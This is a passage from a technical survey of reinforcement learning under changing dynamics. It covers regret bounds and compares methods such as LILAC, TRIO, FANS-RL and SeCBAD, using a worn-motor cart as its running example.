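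A learner can also limit old data with periodic resets or with discounting, which works like the forgetting factor described earlier. Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that both methods achieve the same rate as a sliding window in bandits.

### Why no learner can do better

Besbes and colleagues proved that no learner can achieve a better rate. Their proof constructs an environment that, for T = 1,000,000 and V = 1, works roughly as follows. The run consists of 100 batches of 10,000 steps. In each batch, one option chosen at random has an average reward of 0.51, and every other option has an average reward of 0.50. Distinguishing the two averages takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 observations, so the batch is over by the time the agent could reliably identify the better option. The agent therefore loses a good part of 0.01 at every step,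 which adds up to a regret on the order of 10,000. The environment changes by only 0.01 between batches, so the total change stays within V. For K options, the lower bound on regret is (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to a constant.

The hardest environment to follow is therefore one with many small changes, each just too small to detect in time. A few large changes are easier. Suppose the run consists of L regimes and the agent knows when each begins. It can start afresh each time, with a regret of about √n in a regime of n steps. If the regimes are equally long, the total is

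L · √(T/L) = √(LT)

With one changepoint in a million steps, L is 2 and the regret is about 1,400. The hard example has 100 regimes, so its regret is 10,000, which matches the result from the variation formula.

A fixed window can't achieve this. Each changepoint may spoil up to W steps, so the regret is about T/√W + LW, and even the best window only reduces it to L^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or 12,600 for two regimes. Wei and Luo (2021) point out in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that scheduled restarts and fixed discounting have the same limitation. To do better, an agent must respond to the changes themselves, which is a good argument for detectors like those in the previous section.

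### When actions determine what the agent sees

A bandit agent can try any option at any time, but an agent in an MDP first has to reach the state it wants to learn about. Old data can mislead it about how to get there.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give an example that amounts to two rooms with two buttons in each. One button moves the agent to the other room and the other does nothing, but from time to time the buttons swap roles. An unlucky agent may spend 1,000 steps pressing the button that does nothing, change rooms once when the buttons swap, and then choose the wrong button again. After 4,000 steps of this, it estimates that one button in each room works about once in 1,000 presses and the other never works, even though at every step one of the two buttons worked. The average of several easy environments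 can look like one in which it is almost impossible to get anywhere.

Their remedy is to make the agent more optimistic. It plans with the most favourable dynamics that are roughly consistent with its window of data, and they widen the range of dynamics it considers beyond what noise alone would justify. This keeps open the possibility that a button works. For an MDP with S states and A actions, the regret is at most about

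D · V^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4)

where D is the longest average time that the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route. A version of the algorithm that tunes its own window achieves the same rate without knowing V. The rate is worse than in a bandit: T^(3/4) is about 32,000 for a million steps, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3).

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, recovered the better rate for problems that break into episodes of H steps. Their agent learns the value of each action directly, without a model of the dynamics, and erases everything it has learned on a fixed schedule. They also proved a lower bound for all learners:

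- Their algorithm: at most about S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · V^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3)
- Any algorithm, in the worst case: at least about S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · V^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

The two bounds differ only by a factor of H^(1/3), apart from constants and logarithms. The proof of the lower bound divides the run into segments and changes the dynamics between them so that nothing learned in one segment helps in the next. In a simulated task with abrupt changes, the algorithm earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts. However, it needs to know V to set its restart schedule. A version that does not need V adds a term of H^(3/4) · T^(3/4) to the regret.

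Wei and Luo removed this requirement without the extra term. Their method, MASTER, runs copies of a learning algorithm designed for a fixed environment, starting them at random times and running them for different periods. This can reveal changes that the agent's current behaviour would hide, such as when an action it has stopped trying becomes the best one. Each new copy explores from scratch, and if it earns more than the older estimates allowed, which is a sign that the environment has changed, MASTER restarts. It also restarts if rewards fall well below expectations. For problems with episodes, the regret grows as the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where T now counts episodes, and the method requires neither L nor V in advance. Without episodes, it requires D or the amount of change in advance to achieve this rate.

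This is close to the best possible in theory, but the method may be useless in practice. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, included the constants and logarithms that such formulas leave out. They proved that MASTER's tests cannot detect any change in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, which is about two years at 20 rounds per second. Its regret guarantee is not useful until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, or more than 600,000 years at the same rate. In simulated bandits with abrupt changes, agents that used quickest change detection, the family of tests that includes the cumulative-sum test, consistently did better than MASTER. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports a large gap between theory and practice for the scheduled restarts of Mao and colleagues.

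### Continuous states and the danger of old data

All the MDP results so far that depend on S and A assume finitely many states. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so a learner has to generalise from the positions it has visited to those it has not. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved bounds for this case in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, using Gaussian processes to model the dynamics. Their agent plans with the model's average prediction, plus a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain.

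They split the model's error into two parts. The first is the ordinary uncertainty, which the Gaussian process calculates and which shrinks as data accumulate. The second comes from changes in the dynamics since the oldest data in use, and the model's own uncertainty doesn't include it, as in the worn-motor example. If the agent uses data from at most p episodes in a run of N, the regret is at most about

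N · √(γ³/p) + γ · p^(3/2) · P

where P is the total change in the dynamics and γ measures how complex they are to learn. For common smooth models, γ grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. With p close to √N, which would mean resetting about every ten episodes in a run of 100, the regret grows roughly as (1 + P) · N^(3/4). If the agent keeps everything, p equals N and the second term grows as N^(3/2), which is faster than the number of episodes and so guarantees nothing.

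Iten and colleagues conclude that an agent must limit the influence of old data. Their bound alone doesn't prove this, since it is an upper limit and an agent might do better, but their experiments support the conclusion. In one, starting in the tenth episode, the motor that swings up a pendulum gradually lost half its strength. Agents that used resets or a sliding window recovered, while an agent that kept all its data continued to lose reward at a steady rate.

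They also tested a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and slide into a parking spot. From episode 14, they gradually reduced its maximum throttle until sliding no longer worked and the car had to park conventionally. After 30 episodes, the agent that reset its data could park, but the agent that kept all its data could not. In the neural-network experiments, they tuned the window length and the reset period. Every experiment used a gradual loss of strength, so the results do not show how well the methods cope with sudden or recurring changes.

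### Knowing what changed, and still having to recompute

Even if an agent is told exactly how the dynamics have changed, it still has to update its plan. This can be slow because a small change in the dynamics can alter the best action in many situations. If a bridge closes, for example, the best route may change for drivers all over a city.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, proved a worst-case version of this for the smallest possible change, which moves probability from one next state to another for a single state and action. Keeping even an approximate value for the best policy up to date takes almost S · A · H operations per change on average, roughly the number of combinations of state, action and time step. This holds even if the agent only needs to tell whether the best policy is worth at least H/4 or at most H/100. The proof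 assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that no method for solving certain logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination.

Adding a new action takes much less computation than changing an existing one. The time for the update depends on the episode's length and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise a state's value, while a change to an existing action can also lower it.

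Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may therefore be better than updating. They also warn that worst-case results are never conclusive in deep learning. Their theorem doesn't rule out fast updates for a particular robot, where a small change in the dynamics often calls for a small change in behaviour.

### When the agent never learns which task it was in

A known set of possible tasks should make adaptation easier, but learning that set can itself be extremely hard. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, studied an agent that faces one of M possible MDPs in each episode, drawn at random. The agent is never told which one, even afterwards. In the worst case, it needs at least about

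(SA/M)^M

episodes to find a nearly optimal policy. For a problem with 40 combinations of state and action, as in the cart example with 20 positions, this is 400 episodes for two tasks, about 33,000 for five and about a million for ten.

The worst case resembles a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns the reward, and only in one of the tasks. A wrong sequence gives no clue about what was wrong. The agent can't work through the tasks one at a time because it can't sort its experience by task.

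Learning is no longer exponentially hard if the agent is told at the end of each episode which task it faced. Regret then grows only as the square root of the number of steps. A designer who trains an agent in simulation can provide this information, because the mass and motor gain are settings of the simulator. The exponential difficulty also disappears if every action in every state has noticeably different effects in any two tasks, the episodes are long enough to tell the tasks apart, and the agent starts with a reasonably good model of each. Carts with gains of 1.0 and 0.5 meet the first condition, because every push, from any position, gives some evidence about the gain.

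The starting model also matters in practice. In a simulation with seven tasks, an agent that was told the true task after each episode found the best policy. An agent that had to infer the task did equally well when it started with a good model, but settled on a worse policy when it started with a random one.

### How a few hidden parameters avoid the worst case

The lower bounds on regret depend on environments in which experience from before a change is useless afterwards. In a hidden-parameter MDP, that experience stays useful. Suppose the cart's gain is always either 1.0 or 0.5, and the agent already has a good policy for each. After a change, it only has to recognise which gain applies.

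The cumulative-sum test from the previous section detects such a switch in about 16 pushes, and the agent can then change policy immediately. The test also gives a false alarm about once every 19,000 pushes, and correcting it takes about 16 more. In a million pushes with 100 switches, the agent would use the wrong policy for about 1,600 pushes after real switches and 850 after false alarms. The formula √(LT) gives a regret of about 10,000, even for a problem with only one state.

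The formula leaves out constants, so comparing how the losses grow is more meaningful than comparing their totals. An agent that knows the two possible gains loses about 16 pushes per switch, whether the regimes last a thousand pushes or a million, though this loss increases slowly if the agent raises its threshold to keep false alarms rare. A learner without this knowledge loses √(T/L) per regime, which grows with the length of the regime because there may always be a slightly better action that it has not yet identified.

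If the parameter can take any value and keeps drifting, the advantage is smaller. The closest result is Wei and Luo's bound for linear MDPs, in which d known features describe each state and action. The regret still grows as V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), but a factor of d^(4/3), which can be much smaller, replaces the dependence on the number of states and actions. For example, a robot with eight measured quantities, each divided into ten levels, has 100 million states. The factor S^(1/3) in the bound of Mao and colleagues is then 464, which raises a regret of 10,000 to 4.6 million, more than all the reward available in a million steps. With three features, the factor d^(4/3) is about 4, so the same regret rises to only about 43,000.

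A learner still has to find the right description of its environment. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much regret this adds when the environment doesn't change. The agent sees n different observations, but a few hidden states determine the dynamics. If the agent ignores this structure, its regret over T steps can grow as √(nT). If it first learns which observations belong together, it can reduce regret to about √T + n. For 10,000 observations and a million steps, regret falls from about 100,000 to 11,000, of which 10,000 comes from learning the structure.

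An agent that learns the structure before deployment doesn't have to learn it during deployment. This is the main advantage of both the hidden-parameter approach and meta-reinforcement learning, but the theorems on changing environments don't capture it because they measure regret from the first step of an untrained learner. They also don't account for changes drawn from a family the agent has already practised on. Their guarantees don't extend to deep networks either. Iten and colleagues, for example, proved their bound for Gaussian processes but used neural networks for their larger simulations.

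A Dreamer agent that relearns after an alarm is closer to the learner in the theorems, although it keeps some of what it learned earlier. It also depends on changes being rare. If the model car's grip had changed every 10,000 steps, about as long as the car took to adapt to the socks, it would have spent all its time relearning.

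## Assumptions about when and how regimes change

An agent that relearns after every change needs changes to be rare. It can adapt much faster if it has information about when changes happen or which regimes usually follow which. If a motor loses a little strength each day, yesterday's gain is a good estimate of today's, but measurements taken on carpet are little help once a robot steps onto ice. Designers build assumptions about such patterns into their models, and each one rules out some changes that a real machine may meet.

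### A sequence the agent can learn

In the original hidden-parameter MDP, each task's parameter comes from the same prior, whatever the last task was like. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, replaced this with a rule that links each episode to the next:

p(θ_{i+1} | θ_i)

Here θ_i is the value of the hidden parameters in episode i. They stay fixed during the episode and can affect both the dynamics and the reward. Xie and colleagues call this setting a dynamic-parameter MDP (DP-MDP).

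Knowing the rule is valuable when episodes are short. A trip of the cart lasts ten pushes, but an agent that starts from the prior needs 16 to estimate the worn motor's gain to within 0.05. If the gain was 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 on the last three trips, an agent that has learned the rule can predict 0.7 before the first push of the next trip.

Their method, LILAC (Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic), describes each episode by a short vector m_i and learns to predict the next vector. It maximises the sum of two quantities:

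L_rep = E[ Σ_i ( Σ_t log p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t, m_i) − KL( q(m_i|τ_i) ‖ p(m_i|m_{i−1}) ) ) ]

L_RL = E[ Σ_t ( r_t − log π(a_t|s_t, m_i) ) ]

L_rep resembles VariBAD's objective, with an encoder q that reads the full record of the episode, τ_i, but its KL term compares m_i with a prediction based on the previous episode. Reducing this term trains the predictor and also favours vectors that follow one another predictably. L_RL is the reward plus a bonus for varied actions, which helps exploration.

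During training, the policy receives the vector inferred from the whole episode. At deployment, it receives only the predicted vector, which stays fixed until the episode ends.

Xie and colleagues tested LILAC on simulated robots whose conditions followed circles or sine waves. An arm's target moved around a circle between episodes. A running robot's target speed rose and fell, in one version together with the wind, and a small four-legged robot carried a varying load. In another environment, without episodes, the agent collected food pellets while the wind and the strength of its actions changed every 100 steps, on a schedule it knew. Action strength varied by a factor of three, much like a changing motor gain.

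LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than the standard algorithms SAC, PPO and SLAC in every environment, with three runs of each algorithm. SAC and PPO settled on an average behaviour that suited no episode well. SLAC tried to infer the conditions afresh in each episode, and its returns rose and fell with the cycle. LILAC did about equally well whether the arm's target moved by 0.2 or 0.8 radians per episode, and it matched SAC when the target stood still.

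These sequences were very regular. The arm's target returned to its starting point about every 13 episodes, and even the slowest cycle, in the strength of the actions, repeated after about 50 changes. The results show that an agent can learn a repeating pattern of changes. They are weaker evidence about changes that do not repeat, such as a motor wearing out, because the predictor has not been trained on each new gain.

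If the gain dropped suddenly between trips, LILAC would act on a wrong prediction for the whole next trip. With the gain at 0.5 and a prediction of 1.0, the cart would set off four steps before the deadline and stop at 2, because LILAC doesn't update its prediction during a trip. If the gain fell during a trip, the record of that trip would mix two regimes, and a single vector would have to describe both. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume changes happen only between episodes, and they suggest updating the vector during the episode as a natural extension.

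A change in the order of tasks can harm an agent's performance as much as a new task can. Suppose a robot always carries a light crate, then a medium one, then a heavy one, and repeats this cycle until the order is reversed. Every crate is still familiar, but after the medium crate the robot expects the heavy one and gets the light one. It starts every trip with a wrong prediction until it learns the new order.

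### A sequence the agent tracks after training

TRIO, the method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*, trains with many different priors over task parameters and doesn't learn the order in which tasks occur. In each round of training, it draws a random Gaussian prior, which may be narrow or wide, and then draws a task from that prior. One network learns to infer the task's parameters from the prior and the agent's experience, and the policy learns to act on the resulting belief. The designer has to supply the true parameters during training, which is easy in a simulator.

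After deployment, TRIO stores its estimate of each completed task's parameters. It fits a Gaussian process to these estimates and extends the resulting smooth curve by one step. The predicted value and its uncertainty become the prior for the next task. Unlike LILAC, TRIO then updates this prior during the task.

One test of TRIO used a simulated game of minigolf in which the friction of the ground changed over time. The agent lost 1 point for each stroke that stopped short of the hole and 100 points for hitting the ball past it. When the friction followed a sine wave, TRIO did as well as a version that received the correct prior for every task. VariBAD, which starts each task without a forecast, putted softly at first to find out how rough the ground was. These soft putts were sensible on smooth ground but wasted strokes on rough ground.

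In another test, the course grew steadily rougher until groundskeepers restored it. TRIO adapted well to the wear but failed just after repairs, because it predicted that friction would keep rising and so hit the ball too hard, sending it past the hole. It needed a few episodes to recover. The same happened with a simulated four-legged robot whose goal sometimes jumped to a new place.

These failures occur because the forecast follows a smooth curve. Its uncertainty is lowest after a long, steady trend, so a jump that ends such a trend does the most damage. In the cart example, TRIO would be most at risk when a new motor was installed, because the agent would set off early and fast to make up for a weakness that was no longer there. How much a wrong first guess matters depends on the task. In minigolf, one overshoot carries the same penalty as 100 short putts, whereas a cart that checks its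 position after every push could still turn back.

### Several causes on a known schedule

LILAC puts everything that changes into one vector. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, argue that separate causes should have separate variables. Suppose a wind w also acts on the cart:

x' = x + g·a + w + noise

The wind may change every few minutes, while the motor wears over months. If wind and wear can each take ten values, there are 100 combinations but only 20 separate values to learn. An agent can tell the two apart by pushing in both directions, since wind adds to a forward push and subtracts from a backward one, while wear weakens both.

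Their method, FANS-RL, learns a set of such variables, called change factors, along with which parts of the state each factor affects and how each factor depends on the factors' previous values. Some factors affect the dynamics and others the reward. Feng and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about cause and effect, the agent's data are enough to identify which parts of the state change, even though the factors are hidden. The rules governing the hidden factors are not identifiable in the same way.

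FANS-RL beat LILAC, TRIO and VariBAD in simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each. For continuous change, Feng and colleagues compared it only with LILAC because the other methods did not apply. Its lead over the other methods was larger when wind, gravity and target speed changed together. When they removed one component at a time, the separate factors mattered most. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg using camera images, FANS-RL's best average return was 18.0, against 12.5 for the runner-up. Only the target's position changed in that task, so the result is not evidence about changing dynamics.

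FANS-RL can handle change within an episode, but it makes the strong assumption that sudden changes happen at the same steps in every episode. The agent updates its estimate of the factors only at those steps. This suits a factory robot that picks up a load at step 50 of every cycle, but if the robot's motor fails at step 51, the agent keeps its old estimate until the next scheduled change, which may be in the next episode. For smooth change, the agent updates its estimate at every step and carries the last one over to the next episode.

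### Regimes that end at random

The available bandwidth of an internet connection often stays roughly constant for a while and then jumps without warning. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* models this pattern by assuming that each regime lasts for a random time, after which the hidden parameters take a new value unrelated to the old one. The agent can't forecast these changes, but it can estimate how long ago the last one happened.

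The paper's method, SeCBAD, keeps a probability for every possible answer. Let G_t be the number of steps in the current regime so far. At each step, either the regime continues and G_t is one more than before, or a new regime has begun and G_t is 1. The update is

p(G_t = i, τ_t) = Σ_k p(G_{t−1} = k, τ_{t−1}) · p(G_t = i | G_{t−1} = k) · p(newest transition | earlier data in the regime)

where τ_t is the history up to step t. The middle factor is the prior probability that the regime continues or ends. The last factor is high when the newest transition agrees with the other data assigned to the same regime. Dividing by the total over all i turns the results into probabilities.

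Each possible length also implies its own belief about the hidden parameters, based only on the last i transitions. The agent's overall belief is a mixture:

b_t(θ) = Σ_i p(G_t = i | τ_t) · b(θ | last i transitions)

In practice, SeCBAD uses only the most probable length when it acts, which made little difference to its performance.

The first test of the idea used a grid of 20 cells. One cell gave rewards more often than the rest, and which cell this was changed at random times. An agent followed a fixed path, and two beliefs were calculated from the same observations. The belief that allowed for regimes tracked the best cell closely, while an ordinary belief was slower to react.

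SeCBAD was then tested on five simulated running tasks in which the target direction, speed or location jumped during the episode. It scored higher than VariBAD, FANS-RL and a plain recurrent network. FANS-RL and the recurrent network did fairly well when a single step was enough to reveal the target, but fell behind when the agent had to combine information from several steps.

Another experiment lengthened the episodes from 100 to 500 steps but kept the average regime length the same. VariBAD did worse as the number of regimes per episode grew, while SeCBAD's performance hardly changed. With five regimes in an episode, only about a fifth of what VariBAD must reconstruct in training belongs to the current regime.

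In all of these tests, the goal changed and the physics stayed the same. Another test, on controlling the bit rate of video calls, was closer to a change in dynamics because the network conditions varied. On that test, SeCBAD performed almost as well as an agent that was given the true conditions.

SeCBAD can use any prior for the length of a regime. In one of the running tasks, the agent did about equally well with a prior that gave the regime a constant 1 in 80 chance of ending at each step as it did with a more accurate prior. SeCBAD's benefit seems to come mainly from setting aside data from earlier regimes, and much less from knowing how long regimes last.

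### How many weak pushes does it take?

The worn motor example shows why the prior matters so little. Suppose the agent has made 100 pushes with a healthy motor, so its belief about the gain has mean 0.990 and variance 1/416. The gain then drops to 0.5. The agent assumes a 1 in 100 chance of a change at each push, and that after a change its belief would reset to the original prior, with mean 0.75 and variance 0.0625.

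For simplicity, this comparison considers only two explanations, no change and a change at the true moment. Their prior probabilities differ only in the factor for one push, which is 0.99 for no change and 0.01 for a change, so no change starts out 99 times as likely. The weak pushes must provide ln 99, or 4.60 nats, of evidence for a change to make the two equally likely.

If the agent knew that the gain could only be 1.0 or 0.5, each typical weak push would supply 0.5²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.5 nats, and ten pushes would be enough. But the agent doesn't know the new gain. For n pushes with average movement ȳ, a normal belief with mean μ and variance v has a log probability of

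−½ ln(1 + nv/σ²) − n(ȳ − μ)² / (2(σ² + nv))

plus terms that are the same for both explanations. The noise variance σ² is 0.25. With ȳ equal to the true gain of 0.5, the results are:

| Weak pushes | No change | Change at the true moment | Evidence for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.43 | −0.98 | 3.45 |
| 13 | −5.62 | −1.11 | 4.51 |
| 14 | −6.00 | −1.14 | 4.86 |
| 20 | −8.16 | −1.31 | 6.84 |

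The evidence passes 4.60 at the fourteenth push. After 20 pushes, the odds are more than nine to one in favour of a change, and the estimate based on the new regime alone is 0.54. The filter designed for a fixed gain needed 916 pushes to reach 0.55. The full method also includes possible changes a push or two before or after the true one. These fit the data almost as well, so the total probability of a recent change passes one half a few pushes sooner.

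A prior rate of 1 in 80 would bring the break-even point forward to 13 pushes, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would delay it to 21. The break-even point depends on the logarithm of the prior, so a tenfold error in the prior shifts it by only about seven pushes. This agrees with the small effect of the prior on SeCBAD's performance.

At the break-even point, the mixture has two separate peaks. If nothing has changed, the gain is probably near 0.93, and if the motor has worn, it is probably near 0.56. The average of the two is 0.74, which is unlikely under either explanation. Acting on the most probable length avoids planning for that value, but behaviour switches suddenly when a different length becomes the most probable.

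Regimes also have to last long enough for the agent to recognise them. If the motor switched between the two gains every ten pushes, many regimes would end before the evidence was conclusive.

### Slow drift in a model of sudden jumps

In one of SeCBAD's test runs, the target direction changed so little that the agent treated two regimes as one. This was harmless because almost the same behaviour suited both. Under gradual drift, however, all the individual changes are too small to notice, even though they add up.

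Suppose the cart's gain falls by 0.0005 with every push, from 1.0 to 0.5 over 1,000 pushes. If the same calculation compares a single regime with two regimes with a switch halfway through, two regimes become the better explanation only after about 600 pushes. By then the gain is 0.70, but the agent's estimate is about 0.85, the average over all 600 pushes. An agent with a forgetting factor of 0.99 would overestimate the gain by only about 0.05, with random errors of about 0.035.

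When the agent detects a change, it drops the older half of its data and its estimate falls to about 0.78. The error then starts to grow again. The true gain declines smoothly, but the agent's estimate falls in steps that are far apart, so the agent acts on a gain that is too high most of the time. It does eventually detect the drift, which a detector with a moving baseline can miss altogether.

Testing more possible changepoints would shorten the steps somewhat, but the model still could not represent that the next gain will be slightly lower than the last. SeCBAD assumes that each new value is unrelated to the old one, so it also cannot use a recurring order of regimes, as when a motor alternates between two loads. DynaMITE-RL, described earlier, learns such links between regimes.

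### Recognising conditions met before

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* uses much the same calculation to detect changes, with a constant chance of a change at each step, but adds a library of distributions. During training, the robot fits a normal distribution to its recent states, actions and next states. When it detects a change, it compares the data from the latest regime with the distributions in the library. If none is close enough, it adds a new one, which the researchers call a situation. A neural network predicts the robot's movements from the state, the action and the current situation.

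This approach suits a vehicle that drives from grass to gravel and back, because it can reuse a description it has already learned. In tests on a real ground vehicle on rough terrain and a simulated drone in changing wind, it reportedly performed better than reinforcement-learning baselines and physics-based controllers, and learned from less data.

After training, the robot adds no new situations to its library and always selects the closest stored one. If a motor wore gradually, the robot would therefore switch abruptly from one stored situation to another, even if the motor's true condition lay between them. The planner also assumes that the current situation will last for the whole plan. A vehicle approaching the edge of an icy patch plans as if the ice continued, and corrects the plan only once its wheels regain grip.

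The library can also register a change in the robot's behaviour as a change in the world. The fitted distribution covers the robot's states and actions as well as their results, so it shifts when the robot starts to drive faster, even on the same ground. In principle, the same gravel could have two entries in the library, one for slow driving and one for fast.

*TIMRL* (Qi, Li and Huang, 2025) makes no explicit assumption about when the task changes. Its agent has a fixed number of task types, which the designer labels during training, and uses a transformer to classify recent transitions by type. The task can change at any step, and the agent then classifies it again.

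In four simulated tasks with changing directions or speeds, classification accuracy rose from about 60% after the first round of training to 95% after the fifth. It was also about 95% when an episode combined two kinds of task, such as following a direction and reaching a location, but only 80% with three. When Qi and colleagues replaced the classifier's output with random choices, the agent learned slowly or not at all. These tests also changed the goals rather than the dynamics.

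In practice, even this approach depends on how long regimes last. To classify the cart's motor as healthy or worn, an agent could check whether the average movement per push is above or below 0.75. It would be right 69% of the time with one push, and would need 11 pushes from the same regime to reach 95%. A classifier that uses a window of recent data therefore relies on regimes lasting longer than the window, even if this assumption is unstated.

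### A limit on the speed of adaptation

A designer can also leave the timing of changes open and restrict how quickly the agent's model may respond. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, use a learned latent model related to Dreamer's, and update it after every observation. They limit how far the network that infers the latent state may change in one step:

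‖φ_t − φ_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε

where φ_t stands for the network's parameters at time t. Surprise, measured as the negative log probability of the new observation, also widens the safety margins. After a sudden change, the controller is meant to keep further away from its limits while the model catches up.

A speed limit suits gradual drift. If the limit applied directly to the cart's estimated gain and allowed a change of 0.01 per push, the agent could easily follow a drift of 0.0005 per push. But it would need at least 50 pushes to follow a sudden drop from 1.0 to 0.5, even with clear evidence of the drop. Nuchkrua and Boonto nevertheless tested their controller on abrupt changes in simulation, and report that it recovered quickly and stayed safe.

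Their mathematics raises doubts about whether it could keep doing this. They write that large surprises speed up adaptation, but their proof of bounded change assumes a step size of at most η/(1 + S), where η is a constant and S is the surprise, so the limit falls as surprise grows. They also require the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum, so the steps must shrink towards zero. A controller that followed this rule strictly would adapt more and more slowly over time, much like the filter for a fixed gain, and would find late motor failures the hardest to track.

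| Model | When it allows change | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| LILAC | Between episodes, in a sequence it can learn | Familiar tasks in a new order, or a motor that fails mid-trip |
| TRIO | Between tasks, along a smooth curve | A repair that suddenly restores a worn part |
| FANS-RL | Smoothly at any step, or suddenly at fixed steps | A sudden fault at an unscheduled step |
| SeCBAD | Suddenly, at random moments | Slow drift |
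| Library of situations | Suddenly, at random moments, to a stored situation | Wear that falls between two stored situations |
| TIMRL | At any step, to a labelled type of task | Regimes too short to classify |
| Latent model with a speed limit | At any time, but the model adapts slowly | A large, sudden drop in motor strength |

### Changes that the agent causes

All of these models assume that the agent's actions don't affect how the dynamics change. In a DP-MDP, the next value of the hidden parameters depends only on the previous one. FANS-RL's factors depend on earlier factors, TRIO's curve depends on time, and SeCBAD draws new values at random. The assumption fails for many machines, which wear faster when a controller drives them hard.

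Suppose the cart can coast or push at half or full power. Each full-power push permanently lowers the gain by 0.001, while half-power pushes cause no wear. With a healthy motor, the cart can reach position 4 with four full pushes or eight half pushes. Both fit into a ten-step trip and earn the same reward.

If an agent's model assumes that the motor wears at the same rate however it is used, the agent has no reason to prefer the gentler option. If it always uses full power, it needs more pushes per trip as the motor weakens, which speeds up the wear. After about 105 trips, the gain is down to 0.4 and the cart can only just reach position 4 in ten pushes. LILAC or TRIO might track this decline very well, since the gain never falls by more than 0.01 between trips, but they could still ruin the motor even if they timed every trip correctly.

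The obvious fix is to let the rule for how the hidden parameters change depend on the action, p(θ'|θ,a). The agent could then learn that full power reduces the motor's gain and account for this when planning. But the data are very noisy. If the agent fitted a straight line to the movements from successive full-power pushes, it would need about 230 pushes before the estimated slope was two standard errors below zero, and by then the motor would have lost 0.23 of its gain.

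## Whether an agent needs an explicit estimate of the hidden parameter

To track its motor's wear, an agent needs a record of the effects of its pushes. Most of the methods described so far turn this record into an explicit estimate. A separate network, the context encoder, takes recent transitions as input and outputs a few numbers that represent the hidden parameter, which the policy then uses as an input. RL² skips this step. Its recurrent network trains on reward alone, and any information about the gain stays mixed with everything else in its memory.

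In principle, the two designs can act equally well. For the cart with a fixed gain, all the useful evidence about g fits into two running totals, P and h, which a recurrent network can easily store. The disagreement is about whether a network can learn which totals to keep from reward alone, or needs a second training objective that rewards it for identifying the dynamics.

### Memory trained on reward alone

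Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, tested a memory that can do little except keep totals. A network E turns each transition x_i into a vector, and the memory is the sum of these vectors:

m_t = Σ_i E(x_i)

For the cart, E could output the amounts that a push adds to P and h, and the sum would be the exact belief. The network isn't given this E and has to learn one from reward. On simulated robots whose physics or goals varied between episodes, the sum did about as well as a standard recurrent network and a transformer. On a set of robot-arm tasks, it did better than both.

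Hwang and colleagues also proved that such a sum can support the best possible policy. However, for T transitions of n numbers each, the proof uses a memory of 2nT + 1 numbers, which is more than the whole history contains, so the experiments are better evidence that a small memory is enough. A sum also ignores the order of the transitions, which is right only if the parameter cannot change. Ten strong pushes followed by ten weak ones leave the same memory as the same pushes in reverse order, although the motor has worn out in the first case and been repaired in the second.

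*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) provides the broadest evidence for ordinary recurrent networks. Their recurrent agent at least matched specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments, which included robots with hidden density and friction. They argue that earlier recurrent agents did badly because of implementation choices. Changing the learning algorithm increased the return 6.8-fold in one environment, and shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 more than doubled it in another. Hoppmann and Scholz count this sensitivity to sequence length against recurrent agents, since the best length varies by problem.

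Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, thought the evidence of Ni and colleagues was too limited for meta-reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues had compared their agent with only one meta-reinforcement learning method that infers the task, VariBAD, and had given their own agent extra tuning. When Beck and colleagues tuned all methods equally, an ordinary recurrent network often performed poorly. It performed much better with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork uses the agent's memory to set the policy's weights, instead of the policy receiving that memory as another input.

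The recurrent hypernetwork beat the methods that infer the task in three grid worlds and on two of four robot tasks, and roughly matched them on the other two. Only one of the robot tasks, a walker with 65 hidden parameters, changed the physics. On that task, one method that inferred the task learned slightly faster and another reached a slightly higher final return, so the result for changing dynamics was close to a tie. Both methods used descriptions of the true task in training, which the recurrent agent did not use.

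*METTA* (2026) reports that an agent with a more adaptive memory generalised much better than RL² to unfamiliar families of robot-arm tasks. Together with Beck and colleagues' results, this suggests that the performance of the simplest recurrent design is a poor guide to what agents with memory can do.

### The argument for a context encoder

*Observations Meet Actions* (2025) makes the usual argument for a separate encoder, which is that a single policy trained across varied dynamics has to infer the dynamics and control the agent at the same time, and this uses up its capacity as the tasks become more complicated. The paper also concedes that a separate encoder adds parameters and new ways to fail.

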